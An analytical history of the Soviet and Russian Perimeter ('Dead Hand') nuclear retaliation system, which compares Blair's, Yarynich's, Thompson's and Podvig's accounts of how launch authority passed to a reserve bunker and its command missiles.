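# Perimeter: the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation without the leadership, and the officers kept in its launch decision

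## The fear of losing the leadership in a first strike

Perimeter is a Soviet, and now Russian, system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Sensors detect nuclear explosions, equipment checks whether the lines to the high command still work, and by most accounts a small crew of officers in a protected bunker then decides whether to send the launch order. The system entered service in about 1985 and is usually called Dead Hand in the West.

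Russia still has Perimeter. In September 2026, press reports said that Moscow had reactivated the system. The analyst Pavel Podvig (2026) replied in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that nobody had ever switched it off. Building work had prompted the reports. Russia has greatly enlarged and modernised a secret command centre inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen, in the Urals, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). The officers' role is less certain in today's version than in the Soviet one. In *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) cites one of Perimeter's developers, who says that the modernised system can launch without the final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode.

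### Missiles with nobody to order them

A decapitation strike is meant to kill a country's leaders and cut their communications before they can order retaliation. The attacker does not have to find and destroy every silo. If the strike works, thousands of warheads are undamaged, but the people entitled to order their use are dead or in a shelter with no working communications.

Soviet specialists estimated how many missiles the country could launch after an all-out American strike. The American analyst John Hines collected interviews with retired Soviet officers, weapons builders and party officials in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). One of them, Aleksei Kalashnikov, had tested missiles for decades and had headed the science committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates the land-based missiles. He calculated that the Soviet Union could launch 2 per cent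 of its missiles, while two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 per cent. The wiring was a bigger problem than the silos. Kalashnikov said that of every hundred silos that survived, two would be able to fire. A single military cable joined Moscow to the Far East. By his count, the Soviet Union had no command centres that could survive any attack, while the United States had eight.

Kalashnikov had lobbied for better warning systems and for command posts inside mountains, and his estimate is the lowest of the three, so it may well be too low. The higher estimates are still bad. He counted 2,558 Soviet launchers in 1975, against 1,710 American ones. Ten per cent of the Soviet total is about 250, and 2 per cent is about 50.

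Fifty missiles could still wreck a country, but planners worried that an attacker might conclude in advance that a well-aimed first strike would leave the reply small or perhaps prevent it. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, told Hines that Soviet calculations assumed the United States would fire first and would aim at weapons and control systems. In the early 1980s his department added night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. He believed that the American Pershing II missiles then arriving in Europe could have no target except the leadership in Moscow.

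### Two kinds of control

Specialists use the term "positive control" for the assurance that weapons will fire when properly ordered, and "negative control" for the assurance that they will not fire otherwise. Every nuclear state wants both, but most measures that strengthen one weaken the other.

Requiring several people to agree to a launch makes a wrongful launch less likely, but it also makes a first strike more likely to prevent retaliation. Suppose, hypothetically, that three people can order a launch, and each has a 90% chance of being alive and reachable when the order is needed. If all three must agree, the chance that they can launch is about 73%. If any one of them can give the order alone, it is 99.9%. Now suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of giving the order wrongly, through error or madness. The chance of a wrongful launch is one in a billion if all three must agree,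 and about three in a thousand if any one is enough. These figures assume that the three fail independently. But one warhead on Moscow could kill them all, and one false alarm could mislead them all, so the 99.9% is too high and the one in a billion is too low.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet designers studied how many people should take part in the launch decision and aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In ordinary peacetime the equipment cannot physically carry out a launch order. This provides very strong negative control, meaning protection against unauthorised use, but it requires somebody with authority to live long enough to unlock the system. Predelegation, which means giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated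 circumstances, reduces the dependence on that person's survival but weakens negative control.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Rocket Forces, according to a book by the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich that Podvig cites. One centre obeyed, but the others recognised a mistake and did not follow the procedure. This was an excellent result for negative control, which is meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. It is less comforting for positive control, which is meant to ensure that valid orders are carried out, because a command system under nuclear attack would probably produce orders that looked odd.

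### Why the Soviet Union planned to wait

How badly a country suffers from this conflict depends a good deal on when it plans to fire. The best guide to Soviet thinking on this is Gennady Khromov, who worked from the 1960s with the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms programmes. Khromov handwrote comments in a copy of a book that Podvig had edited, and in 2019 Podvig published two of them on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. They correct the book's terms, which came from American debates.

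Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike. A *vstrechnyy udar* (literally "meeting strike"), or launch on warning, is launched before any enemy warhead has landed, so the leaders who order it can rely only on their sensors. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* ("retaliatory-meeting strike"), or launch under attack, follows the first explosions on the country's own territory but is launched while the attack is still arriving. In an *otvetnyy udar* ("retaliatory strike"), the country absorbs the attack and then fires whatever weapons have survived. English-speaking specialists call this retaliation after ride-out.

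Khromov wrote that the order for launch under attack could go out only after the first nuclear detonations on the country's territory, and that the leaders would use the minutes between the alarm and the first impact to decide and prepare. By his account, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Its primary option was to ride out an attack before retaliating, because this placed fewer demands on the missiles and the command system and gave leaders more time, while the possibility of an earlier launch made an attacker less sure of the result. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the United States, by contrast, included both launch on warning and launch under attack in its war plans.

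The Soviet preference came out of a dispute between missile designers in the late 1960s, known as the "small civil war". Igor Illarionov, an aide to the party secretary Dmitrii Ustinov, described the two sides to Hines. Vladimir Chelomei proposed a missile with six warheads in a weakly protected silo, which suited a first strike. Mikhail Yangel proposed one with four warheads in a silo hard enough to survive an attack. At a meeting in Crimea in July 1969, Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, ordered both, but Yangel's side won the argument over doctrine. Podvig adds that a high-level commission studied the dispute and recommended a "deep second strike", meaning retaliation after ride-out.

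The Soviet missile force was under little pressure to fire before it was hit. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so a good part of the force would survive and could retaliate if orders reached it. Retaliation also required hitting relatively few targets. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

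Soviet early warning developed late and was patchy. The first warning radars served the missile defences around Moscow, and the decision to develop an integrated network of radars and satellites came only after 1972, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003). Podvig traces the early radars to sets designed for tracking satellites and for anti-satellite weapons. By the time anyone proposed a network that could support launch on warning, the argument for ride-out was largely over.

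The United States had radars far forward of its own territory. For reasons of geography, the Soviet Union had none, so its radars detected an incoming missile late in its flight. Satellites could detect a launch much sooner. But a careful leader wants two sensors that work on different physical principles to agree before he believes an alarm, since a fault or a trick of the light is unlikely to fool both. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Podvig (1994) writes that the Soviet satellites and radars were meant to work together in this way, but that the Soviet Union never completed the radar network and so could not follow the principle strictly. Even where both sensors covered the same route, the satellites gave a leader who required both to agree no extra time to decide, because he still had to wait for the radars.

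The warning system also produced false alarms. In January 1978, during a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff, the highest Soviet military headquarters. An army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. The satellite system formally entered service in December 1982. Nine months later it reported several missile launches from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. An investigating commission reportedly blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult light. Operators knew that the equipment was unreliable, and Podvig, who recounts both incidents, thinks it unlikely that leaders would have taken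 an irreversible step on the basis of its warnings.

Not every insider agrees that ride-out came first. Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, told Hines that the main aim had been to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and that the forces prepared only for this "retaliatory-meeting" strike. He said satellites gave about thirty minutes' notice, and radar confirmed the attack about fourteen minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. He thought this left more than enough time, even if the leaders took over ten minutes to decide.

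Korobushin's own figures leave less time than he implied. Of the fourteen minutes available, the decision took ten, readiness 60 seconds and transmission 13 seconds, which left less than three minutes. The figures also apply only to missiles launched from American soil. The satellites did not cover all the ocean areas from which a submarine might fire, and when radar alone had to raise the alarm, the system might need to track the target for longer before accepting it. Korobushin may well be right about what the forces could do. Podvig himself says that the system technically allowed launch on warning, and the disagreement is over what the leaders meant to rely on. Khromov is the better source on that question, because his notes make the distinctions that Korobushin's remarks blur. Illarionov's testimony complicates this, because he said the doctrine that won in 1969 was the retaliatory-meeting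 strike, although the equipment to carry one out reliably came later.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union set out to add launch under attack to its options. Engineers hardened the R-36M2 heavy missile, from its electronics to its skin, so that it could take off through nearby nuclear explosions. Its black coating dates from this work. Khromov told Podvig that the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. Improving American accuracy partly explains the expense. In his interview for Hines, Kalashnikov gave a table of American missiles in which the likely miss shrinks from 1.2 kilometres in 1970 to 250 metres in 1985. A silo that can withstand an explosion 1.2 kilometres away may not survive one at 250 metres.

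Russia's stated policy is now closer to launch on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects that this may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. Russia's early-warning sensors have hardly improved to match the policy. In December 2025, Podvig wrote in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, that only one early-warning satellite appeared to be operational, but he said in a later post that the satellites might not be dead yet.

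Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating is a good protection against false alarms, because a computer fault does not cause explosions. But the explosions that confirm an attack may also kill the leaders before they can order a response.

### Who could give the order

The Soviet procedure made this worse by requiring several people and one headquarters to act together. In Podvig's reconstruction, the early-warning command centre passed an alarm to the General Staff, where the duty officer set up a conference call over a dedicated network, Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the party's General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used their terminals to send the preliminary command, which made a later launch possible. The portable terminal, Cheget, is the Russian nuclear briefcase. It came into use in the mid-1980s, at about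 the same time as Perimeter.

A briefcase could not launch anything by itself. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (the 2001 English edition of the book whose Russian edition Khromov annotated), the leader's order went to the central command post of the General Staff. Officers there issued the actual launch order, with one code to authenticate it and others to release the weapons. The system would accept this order only after a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning network. A leader who wanted to strike first would have no such signal, so the command post would have to generate one manually, on the joint instructions of the leader and the defence minister. The chapter concludes that the military could therefore stop a leader from starting a nuclear war alone.

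Beneath the 2019 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a reader asked Podvig whether a frightened General Secretary could get around this procedure. Podvig answered that everybody had to go through the same steps, that no one could skip the preliminary command, and that the designers had made sure the General Secretary did not have sole authority. In a later paper he was a little more guarded, writing that there is no reliable information about exactly who must be on the call, but that it is "almost certain" that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

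This arrangement gave strong negative control, meaning protection against unauthorized launch. But the power to release the whole arsenal lay with a single command post and a few men who mostly worked in one city in peacetime, so a first strike might eliminate it. In the 1960s, when missiles took longer to prepare and planners expected war to follow a long crisis, the military assumed that it would have time to send orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch. A surprise attack on Moscow would leave no time for either. The remedy was to have reserve command posts that could act in the leaders' place, and channels that could carry an order around whatever the enemy had destroyed.

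### The witnesses

Almost everything known about these arrangements comes from a handful of people, some better placed to know than others. According to a note in the 2001 chapter, there was almost no information about the Russian command system, and the chapter's description relied on a few published reports. The most important was a 1995 book by Bruce Blair, an American who had served as a missile launch officer and then studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Blair did more than anyone to make the system known in the West, but he had never worked inside it and depended on what Russians told him.

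Valery Yarynich was an officer in the Rocket Forces who spent his career on command and communications and helped develop Perimeter. He began to publish on the subject in the 1990s, and he is the strongest witness on how the parts fitted together. Podvig's account of the launch procedure relies on Yarynich's book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) for many of its steps, so agreement among Blair, Yarynich and Podvig is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

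Korobushin, who held higher rank, was first deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces for ten years and later ran a General Staff research centre. Iurii Kirshin, a general who had worked on strategy at the General Staff, told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology very well but would not necessarily have known the purpose behind the orders he carried out, because a small group in the General Staff's operations directorate kept the most sensitive questions of doctrine to itself. This makes Korobushin a more reliable source on transmission times than on what the leadership intended.

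Kataev was a civilian who knew the system from the party's side and had no part in operating the missiles. As senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence-industry department from 1967 to 1985, he attended the meetings that approved major weapons, and the papers he kept are one of the few documentary sources on Soviet strategic forces. His testimony and Korobushin's are also less independent than they appear. Hines tried to interview people alone and ask them identical questions, knowing that people remember events in their own favour and that old loyalties affect what they recall. But he interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in, and Kataev had helped arrange several of the key interviews.

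Podvig is an outside analyst. His advantage is that he has compared the documents with the memoirs, questioned people such as Khromov at length, and corrected himself in public. The 2001 chapter described launch on warning as the main Soviet option. He concluded from Khromov's notes that this was wrong, and he published the notes.

### What the name covers

Some of the disagreement among these people is about what "Perimeter" refers to. In the narrow sense, it is a communication system made up of command missiles, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly. Podvig uses this sense, listing Perimeter as one of several channels that could carry an order when others had failed. In the wide sense, the name covers the whole arrangement, including the permission that leaders give in advance, the sensors, the bunker and its crew. Most writers who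 describe Perimeter as a system for retaliating without the leadership mean this. Even *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* uses both senses, calling Perimeter a reserve communication channel and then discussing whether it could start a war by itself.

The term "Dead Hand" is used even more loosely. Podvig describes it as a popular but not quite correct label for the Soviet Union's general approach to nuclear command. Kataev used it more narrowly, for one of two triggers that could set off the command missiles. The other was a direct order from the centre.

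Two experts can disagree about whether Perimeter decides anything and both be right, because one may mean the missiles and the other the whole arrangement. The missiles decide nothing, since they only transmit the orders they receive. For the whole arrangement, the answer depends on who, or what, gives the order in the bunker. Kataev's often repeated statement that the system was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s is ambiguous in the same way. Hines had asked him whether the missiles were operational, so his answer does not show whether anyone had connected them to an automatic trigger.

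Some accounts still conflict after the names are sorted out. Korobushin told Hines in 1992 that an existing system, once switched on in a crisis, would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, holds that the command system never worked that way.

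## How launch authority passed to the bunker

Korobushin and Podvig disagree about how the sequence ended, but both say it began when somebody in authority switched the system on. The leaders had to give the bunker its powers while they were still alive, on terms that took effect only if an attack killed them or cut them off. The sensors and circuits between that permission and the duty crew were there to determine whether this had happened.

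Three published accounts describe the steps. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), a New York Times opinion article, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson 2009), a Wired magazine article, relied mainly on Yarynich. Podvig published the latest account, a summary, in September 2026. All three draw on Yarynich, so their differences are more informative than the points on which they agree.

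| | Blair, 1993 | Thompson, 2009 | Podvig, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who switches it on | The General Staff | A high official | The national leadership |
| When | In a nuclear crisis | In a crisis, or after an ambiguous radar signal | Normally after the warning system detects an attack |
| Where explosions count | In the vicinity | On Soviet soil | On Soviet territory |
| What must be silent | The General Staff | Every link to the General Staff's war room | The leadership |
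| Waiting period | Not mentioned | Probably 15 minutes to an hour | Not mentioned |
| Last step | Equipment forms and sends the launch order, and a small team does mechanical tasks | Whoever is on duty may launch | The reserve post may issue the order, but in Soviet times not automatically |

### A warning or a crisis

In a surprise attack, the sequence starts with data from satellites and radars. In Podvig's 2025 reconstruction, the warning system grades each alarm by size, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at one or two lower command centres may have to confirm an alarm before it goes to the General Staff. An alarm of a massive launch may go there automatically, with the officers evaluating it afterwards. The most senior commanders also had terminals called Krokus, which, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, displayed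 the scale of the attack and the probable impact areas. If the officers judge the alarm false, the sequence stops. Otherwise, the duty officer sets up the conference call between the leaders.

In a crisis that built over days, the leaders could also put the forces on high alert before anybody had fired. Mobile missiles would leave their bases, submarines would put to sea, crews would load nuclear weapons onto bombers, and reserve command posts would start work. The General Staff could order some of these steps itself, but the main decision probably needed the country's leader, since the other side might take the alert for preparation to attack. The designers of Soviet procedures assumed that a serious crisis would come before almost any use of strategic weapons, but they also tried to provide for a surprise attack.

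Podvig thinks the danger of automation lies in the assessment of the warning data and the decision that follows, rather than in the bunker, because equipment already does much of this work and the people involved may simply act on what it shows them.

### The preliminary command

If the leaders agree that the threat is real enough, they send the preliminary command. This physically connects the links of the command system, so that a launch order and its codes can pass through. It also gives at least one reserve command post the legal authority to issue a launch order without hearing from the leaders again, if certain conditions hold. Yarynich's book divides this step into a "permission" and a "direct command", while Podvig uses one name for both.

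The preliminary command does not itself launch anything, and Podvig infers that the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high. But unless someone sends it, the later steps have no effect, and the officers in the bunker have no power to launch even if Moscow is destroyed and all communication lines are dead. Kataev described the same dependence from the party's side. According to the blogger Rijmenants's (2010) summary of Kataev's interview, the automatic trigger worked only after the decision makers had unblocked a "no-fire mechanism" at the centre.

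The accounts differ on who those decision makers were. According to Blair, the General Staff sends what he calls a "fail deadly" message from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. The message contains a component of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally keeps to itself so that lower units cannot launch on their own. Once the bunker has that component, it can fire missiles without further help from Moscow. Podvig insists that the political leadership must authorise the preliminary command, whatever the General Staff does beforehand to raise readiness.

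These versions are consistent if the General Staff transmitted what the leaders had authorised. But Blair may have meant something stronger, because he also asserts that the generals on both sides held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, contrary to popular belief about their presidents' role. His evidence on this point is thin because he was reconstructing a Soviet exercise of November 1984, in which the General Staff would presumably have played the politicians' part as well as its own. Podvig's version is better supported, since it rests largely on Yarynich's book.

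They also differ on timing. Podvig writes that the leaders would normally send the preliminary command only after the warning system had detected an attack. Thompson writes that they would switch the system on in a crisis, or when a radar picked up something ominous but unclear, and then wait. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* allows for both sequences, because in its account a leader whose forces are already on high alert can send the preliminary command without a warning signal.

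If the leaders wait for an alarm before switching the system on, it is on for perhaps an hour or two. If they switch it on at the start of a crisis as long as the Cuban one of 1962, which lasted thirteen days, it is on for about 312 hours, and an accident in any of those hours could satisfy the remaining conditions. But if they wait, the warheads may land before they send the command, and the bunker would then never receive launch authority. Thompson reports that after the Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, Kremlin planners counted on only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. In that time the officers have to validate the alarm and get the leaders onto a call, and the leaders have to agree and send the command.

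### Looking for explosions

Once the preliminary command is in force, the reserve post needs evidence that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory. Accounts differ slightly on what the sensors detect. Thompson's article lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the triggers were light, radioactivity and overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure as a blast wave passes. Kataev's list, as summarized by Rijmenants, includes a flash, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric density.

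Any one of these signs can have an innocent cause. An earthquake shakes the ground, a reactor accident releases radiation, and an exploding ammunition depot produces a flash and a pressure wave. A nuclear explosion near the ground produces all of them, so requiring several signs at once excludes nearly every innocent cause. Korobushin described a combination of signs, but the summary of Kataev joins them with "or", which, read literally, would let an earthquake pass the test. Korobushin's version makes much more sense as engineering, and the "or" may be just loose wording in a second-hand account.

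Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system by accident. Korobushin replied that the system was not on, and that the leadership would activate it only during a crisis. He did not argue that an earthquake gives off no flash or radiation. In 2009 Thompson asked Yarynich about a harder case, in which a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut all happened together. Yarynich answered that a human hand would still be there to prevent a launch. Both men relied on safeguards other than the sensors, Korobushin on the switch that came before them and Yarynich on the people who came after.

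The bunker cannot launch unless the sensors detect an explosion. How many explosions are required is unclear. Thompson's wording suggests that one weapon on Soviet soil is enough. Podvig writes of detonations in the plural but gives no number. The devices Blair describes cover the smallest area, detecting explosions "in the vicinity", apparently of the radio station near Moscow. A network spread over the whole country could tell one explosion from a general attack, but a cluster of instruments around one site might not be able to.

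### The line to the General Staff, and the clock

Explosions alone do not transfer launch authority to the reserve post. If the General Staff is still working, it can consult the leaders and send a launch order in the usual way, so the next test is whether the reserve post can reach the General Staff.

In Thompson's account, the equipment checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room remains. Blair says it registers a break in communications with the General Staff, but does not say whether one broken line is enough. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* refers to the loss of contact with the supreme commander, meaning the country's leader in his wartime role. Podvig's 2025 paper describes the most demanding test, in which the post must establish the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. This version is also the safest, because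 if losing contact with the leader were enough, a fault in his telephone could satisfy the test while the General Staff was unharmed.

All these versions share the weakness that the equipment can detect only a loss of contact. From inside the bunker, a severed cable or a failed transmitter looks the same as a dead General Staff. Adding lines helps only if they fail for separate reasons, since several such lines are unlikely to fail together while the people at the other end are unharmed.

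Thompson alone describes a waiting period. He says that if explosions have occurred but a link survives, the system waits, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If the link keeps working and there are no further signs of attack in that time, the system shuts down, on the assumption that somebody who could order a counterattack is still alive.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an original Soviet plan in which the leader would switch the system on after the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. A leader who had reacted to a false alarm would then have needed a working line to prevent a war, whereas under the plan Thompson describes he needs one only to keep the decision from passing to the bunker. The authorities rejected the original plan, partly because they feared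 that nobody might be able to stop the procedure once it was running.

If the wait is too short, the system could switch off before the main attack arrives. An American land-based missile took about thirty minutes to reach its target, and a Pershing II perhaps ten. If both were launched at the same moment, the first explosion would come about twenty minutes before the main attack. A 15-minute timer would then switch the system off five minutes too early, unless the missiles still in the air counted as a further sign of attack. A one-hour timer would avoid the problem. Nobody has published the real figure, and Thompson's range may well be an outsider's estimate.

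### What the bunker received

If there have been explosions and the line is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. Thompson describes this as an immediate transfer that bypasses the normal layers of command. "Transfer" is slightly misleading, because nobody is left to send anything. In *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the reserve centre launches with its own authorising codes, which must therefore already be there. In Blair's account, the General Staff supplies the missing component earlier, in its message. In both accounts, the bunker has what it needs before the attack, and the tests for explosions and a dead line only remove the last barrier to using it. Launch authority is therefore predelegated, and machines check whether the stated conditions have been met.

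Blair and Yarynich disagreed in public about what happens next. According to Blair's article, the apparatus itself forms the launch order, including the unlock codes, and transmits it. A small team has to be present for certain mechanical procedures, but everything else is automatic. Yarynich replied with a correction in the same newspaper, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". He had cautiously given Blair key details of Perimeter in the early 1990s, according to an article about Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012).

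One published reference list dates the reply to Blair's article to 1 February 1993, but the article did not appear until 8 October 1993. The Independent reported its claims the next day. The correct year for the reply is almost certainly 1994.

Yarynich saw the people in the bunker as the safeguard. Fifteen years later he told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the facility "can" launch, stressing the word. He and Blair agreed about the tests, but Blair thought passing them produced a launch order, while Yarynich thought it gave the people in the bunker permission to issue one. Yarynich is the better witness on this, though he was proud of the system and had a reason to present it as safe. Blair moved towards Yarynich's view and by 2007 was calling the system semi-automatic.

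### Four cases

A false alarm tested the procedure in January 1995, when Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket and the warning went as far as the president's nuclear briefcase. It took about eight minutes to rule out a threat. Blair (1997) used the incident to argue against keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, and warned that Russia's warning and command systems were deteriorating. Podvig, on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), thinks the alarm was less dangerous than people usually believe, because nobody would have launched on an alert alone.

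If the leaders had panicked in 1995 and sent the preliminary command, the sensors would have found no explosions, and the bunker would have had no authority to launch, even if every telephone line in Moscow had failed that morning. Podvig is therefore right about the bunker. But Blair was worried about the leaders, who were alive and in contact with the General Staff and were not restrained by the tests at the reserve post. The policy of waiting for explosions held them back, though Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a frightened leader to abandon that policy.

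Suppose that one foreign warhead explodes in Siberia, through an accident or a rogue officer, and that the General Staff is unharmed. If the leaders have not sent the preliminary command, the bunker plays no part. If they have, the sensors correctly report an explosion, but the line to Moscow is working, so the decision stays in Moscow. In Thompson's version, the clock then runs out and the system shuts down. The leaders still have to decide whether to retaliate. Khromov told Podvig that they might not have done so against a single missile or even a single nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

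Perimeter is designed for a real decapitation strike, in which warheads destroy the Kremlin, the defence ministry and the General Staff's command post, and many more explode across the country. The sensors detect the explosions, the communication lines are dead, and launch authority passes to the bunker, but only if the preliminary command went out in time. If the strike lands while the leaders are still trying to reach one another, the bunker survives but has no authority to launch. The risk of this failure to retaliate, the opposite of a wrongful launch, is why a worried leadership might want to switch the system on early.

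Switching the system on early makes the last case possible. A nuclear warhead could explode by accident near Moscow a week into a crisis, with the preliminary command in force. The flash, shock, radiation and pressure wave would all be real, so no combination of sensors would reject them. The explosion could also wreck the communications centre that carries the lines between the General Staff and the reserve post. The leaders might be alive a few miles away, but no word from them would reach the bunker. The clock would not help, because it stands the system down only if a link survives. The combined result of the tests would be wrong even though each reading was correct.

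The tests fail here because one event has satisfied both. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow during a crisis is one in a million, and the chance that all the lines fail at the same time for an unrelated reason is one in ten thousand. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in ten billion. If the explosion itself has an even chance of cutting the lines, the chance of both is one in two million, five thousand times greater. A designer could not meet the asteroid standard for unauthorised launches by multiplying the odds of failures that share a cause.

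In a crisis, forces on high alert load nuclear weapons onto bombers and send mobile missiles out of their bases, and weapons are more likely to have accidents when they are being moved. An accidental explosion is therefore most likely when the leaders are most likely to have switched the system on. Blair wrote in 1993 that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly increased in a nuclear crisis.

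A well-built system could make this case very rare. If the sensors covered the whole country and the system required explosions in several places, one accident would not trigger it. If the lines to the General Staff ran by widely separated routes, one explosion would be unlikely to cut them all. The Soviet Union may have done both, but the published accounts do not establish whether it did. In Thompson's version, the most detailed of the three, one weapon exploding on Soviet soil and a dead line are enough to pass launch authority to the bunker. The equipment then applies no further test, and preventing a launch is up to the duty crew.

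## The command posts and command missiles that carried the order

A duty crew that decides to launch still has to get the order to the missiles. The attack may have cut the cables that normally carry orders, and it may have killed everyone in the regimental command posts. Perimeter's bunker therefore sends the order by radio to a few command missiles, which broadcast it as they fly over the country. The nuclear missiles that receive it launch without any action by their own crews.

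### From the bunker to the silo

According to Blair, the bunker transmits the order, with its unlock codes, through a low-frequency antenna buried nearby. The signal travels up to 600 miles to command missile sites, which have silos or mobile launchers. Equipment there records the instructions and fires the missile automatically.

"Automatically" here means that nobody at the command missile's own site has to agree. Podvig writes, and The Insider repeats, that the command missiles launch only on a human order from a central or reserve command post. Marina Yesina writes instead that an autonomous system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch them, in *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" retaliatory nuclear strike system* (2026), published in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. She gives no source for this. She also quotes a developer called "Vladimir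 Yarynin", who is probably Valery Yarynich misnamed, so her article is weak evidence against Podvig's account.

Low frequencies suit a buried transmitter because the ground weakens radio waves less at low frequencies. The loss is also smaller in rock that conducts electricity poorly. A signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength at a depth of roughly 503 × √(ρ/f) metres, where ρ is the resistivity of the rock in ohm-metres and f is the frequency in hertz. At 30 kilohertz, that depth is about 9 metres in wet clay with a resistivity of 10 ohm-metres and about 290 metres in dry crystalline rock with a resistivity of 10,000. An antenna in poorly conducting rock can therefore sit deep enough to survive an explosion and still transmit. Low frequencies carry very little information per second, but enough for a short launch order.

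A command missile flies high enough to transmit the launch order directly to distant forces. From a height of 1,000 kilometres, a transmitter has a direct line of sight to everything within about 3,300 kilometres, and a missile on an intercontinental flight usually climbs at least that high. According to Blair, the command missiles fly for 30 minutes, on paths that cross all the missile fields of the former Soviet Union. The United States put radio transmitters on some of its Minuteman missiles for the same purpose.

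According to Podvig, this signal launches the silo missiles that survived the attack, without their crews going through the launch procedures. Later versions also send the order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Blair says that even the missiles on trucks would fire by themselves. Podvig limits the automatic launch to silos, which is easier to believe, at least for submarines and bombers, because a bomber needs a pilot and a submarine's crew has to bring the boat to launching depth.

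### Bypassing the launch crews

In the ordinary procedure, a launch order passes through many people, any of whom may be dead, out of contact or unwilling to obey. Perimeter keeps a few people near the top, in the command post that issues the order, and removes those below, so the launch doesn't depend on anyone else's agreement.

People lower in the chain of command had been useful, because all but one of the command centres that received the mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s ignored it. Officers in the field have no chance to ignore an order that goes straight from a command missile to a silo.

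Having fewer people involved does not always reduce safety. If a hundred launch crews each had a nine in ten chance of refusing to carry out a launch that ought not to happen, about ten would fire anyway, and the chance that all hundred would refuse is less than one in 30,000. A single crew with the same judgement would stop the entire launch nine times out of ten and launch all the missiles the tenth time. In a real attack, if one crew in ten could not bring itself to fire, a hundred crews would still launch about 90 per cent of the surviving missiles, while a single crew would have a one in ten chance of launching none.

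The numbers are invented and assume that the crews judge independently, but they illustrate the risk the Soviet designers took. When the launch depends on one crew instead of many, a mistake or refusal affects the whole force rather than part of it. If more than one reserve post held launch authority at the same time, any one of them could start a wrongful launch, but a refusal at one would no longer prevent retaliation.

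### From decree to combat duty

Work on the command missile began with a government decree of 30 August 1974, according to Rodina's *Russia has modernised the Soviet nuclear system "Perimeter"* (2026), an article in a Russian history magazine. The decree gave the job to Yuzhnoye, the design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine, that Yangel had led. Blair's article places command missiles in the silos of the SS-17, the four-warhead missile that Yangel's side had backed in the 1969 dispute. These silos were hard enough to protect a missile meant for retaliation, so they also suited the missile that carried the order.

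Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* describes some of the command missile's engineering. The designers presented a preliminary design in December 1975, and the missile received the index 15A11. The LPI design bureau in Leningrad developed the radio equipment that replaced the warhead. This nose section had to keep a constant orientation in space for the transmitter to work properly. The missile also carried its own gyroscopic equipment, which determined its bearing when it went on alert and was meant to retain that bearing even after a nuclear strike on the launcher.

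The first successful launch, on 26 December 1979, used a substitute load in place of the real transmitter, so it tested the missile more than the broadcast.

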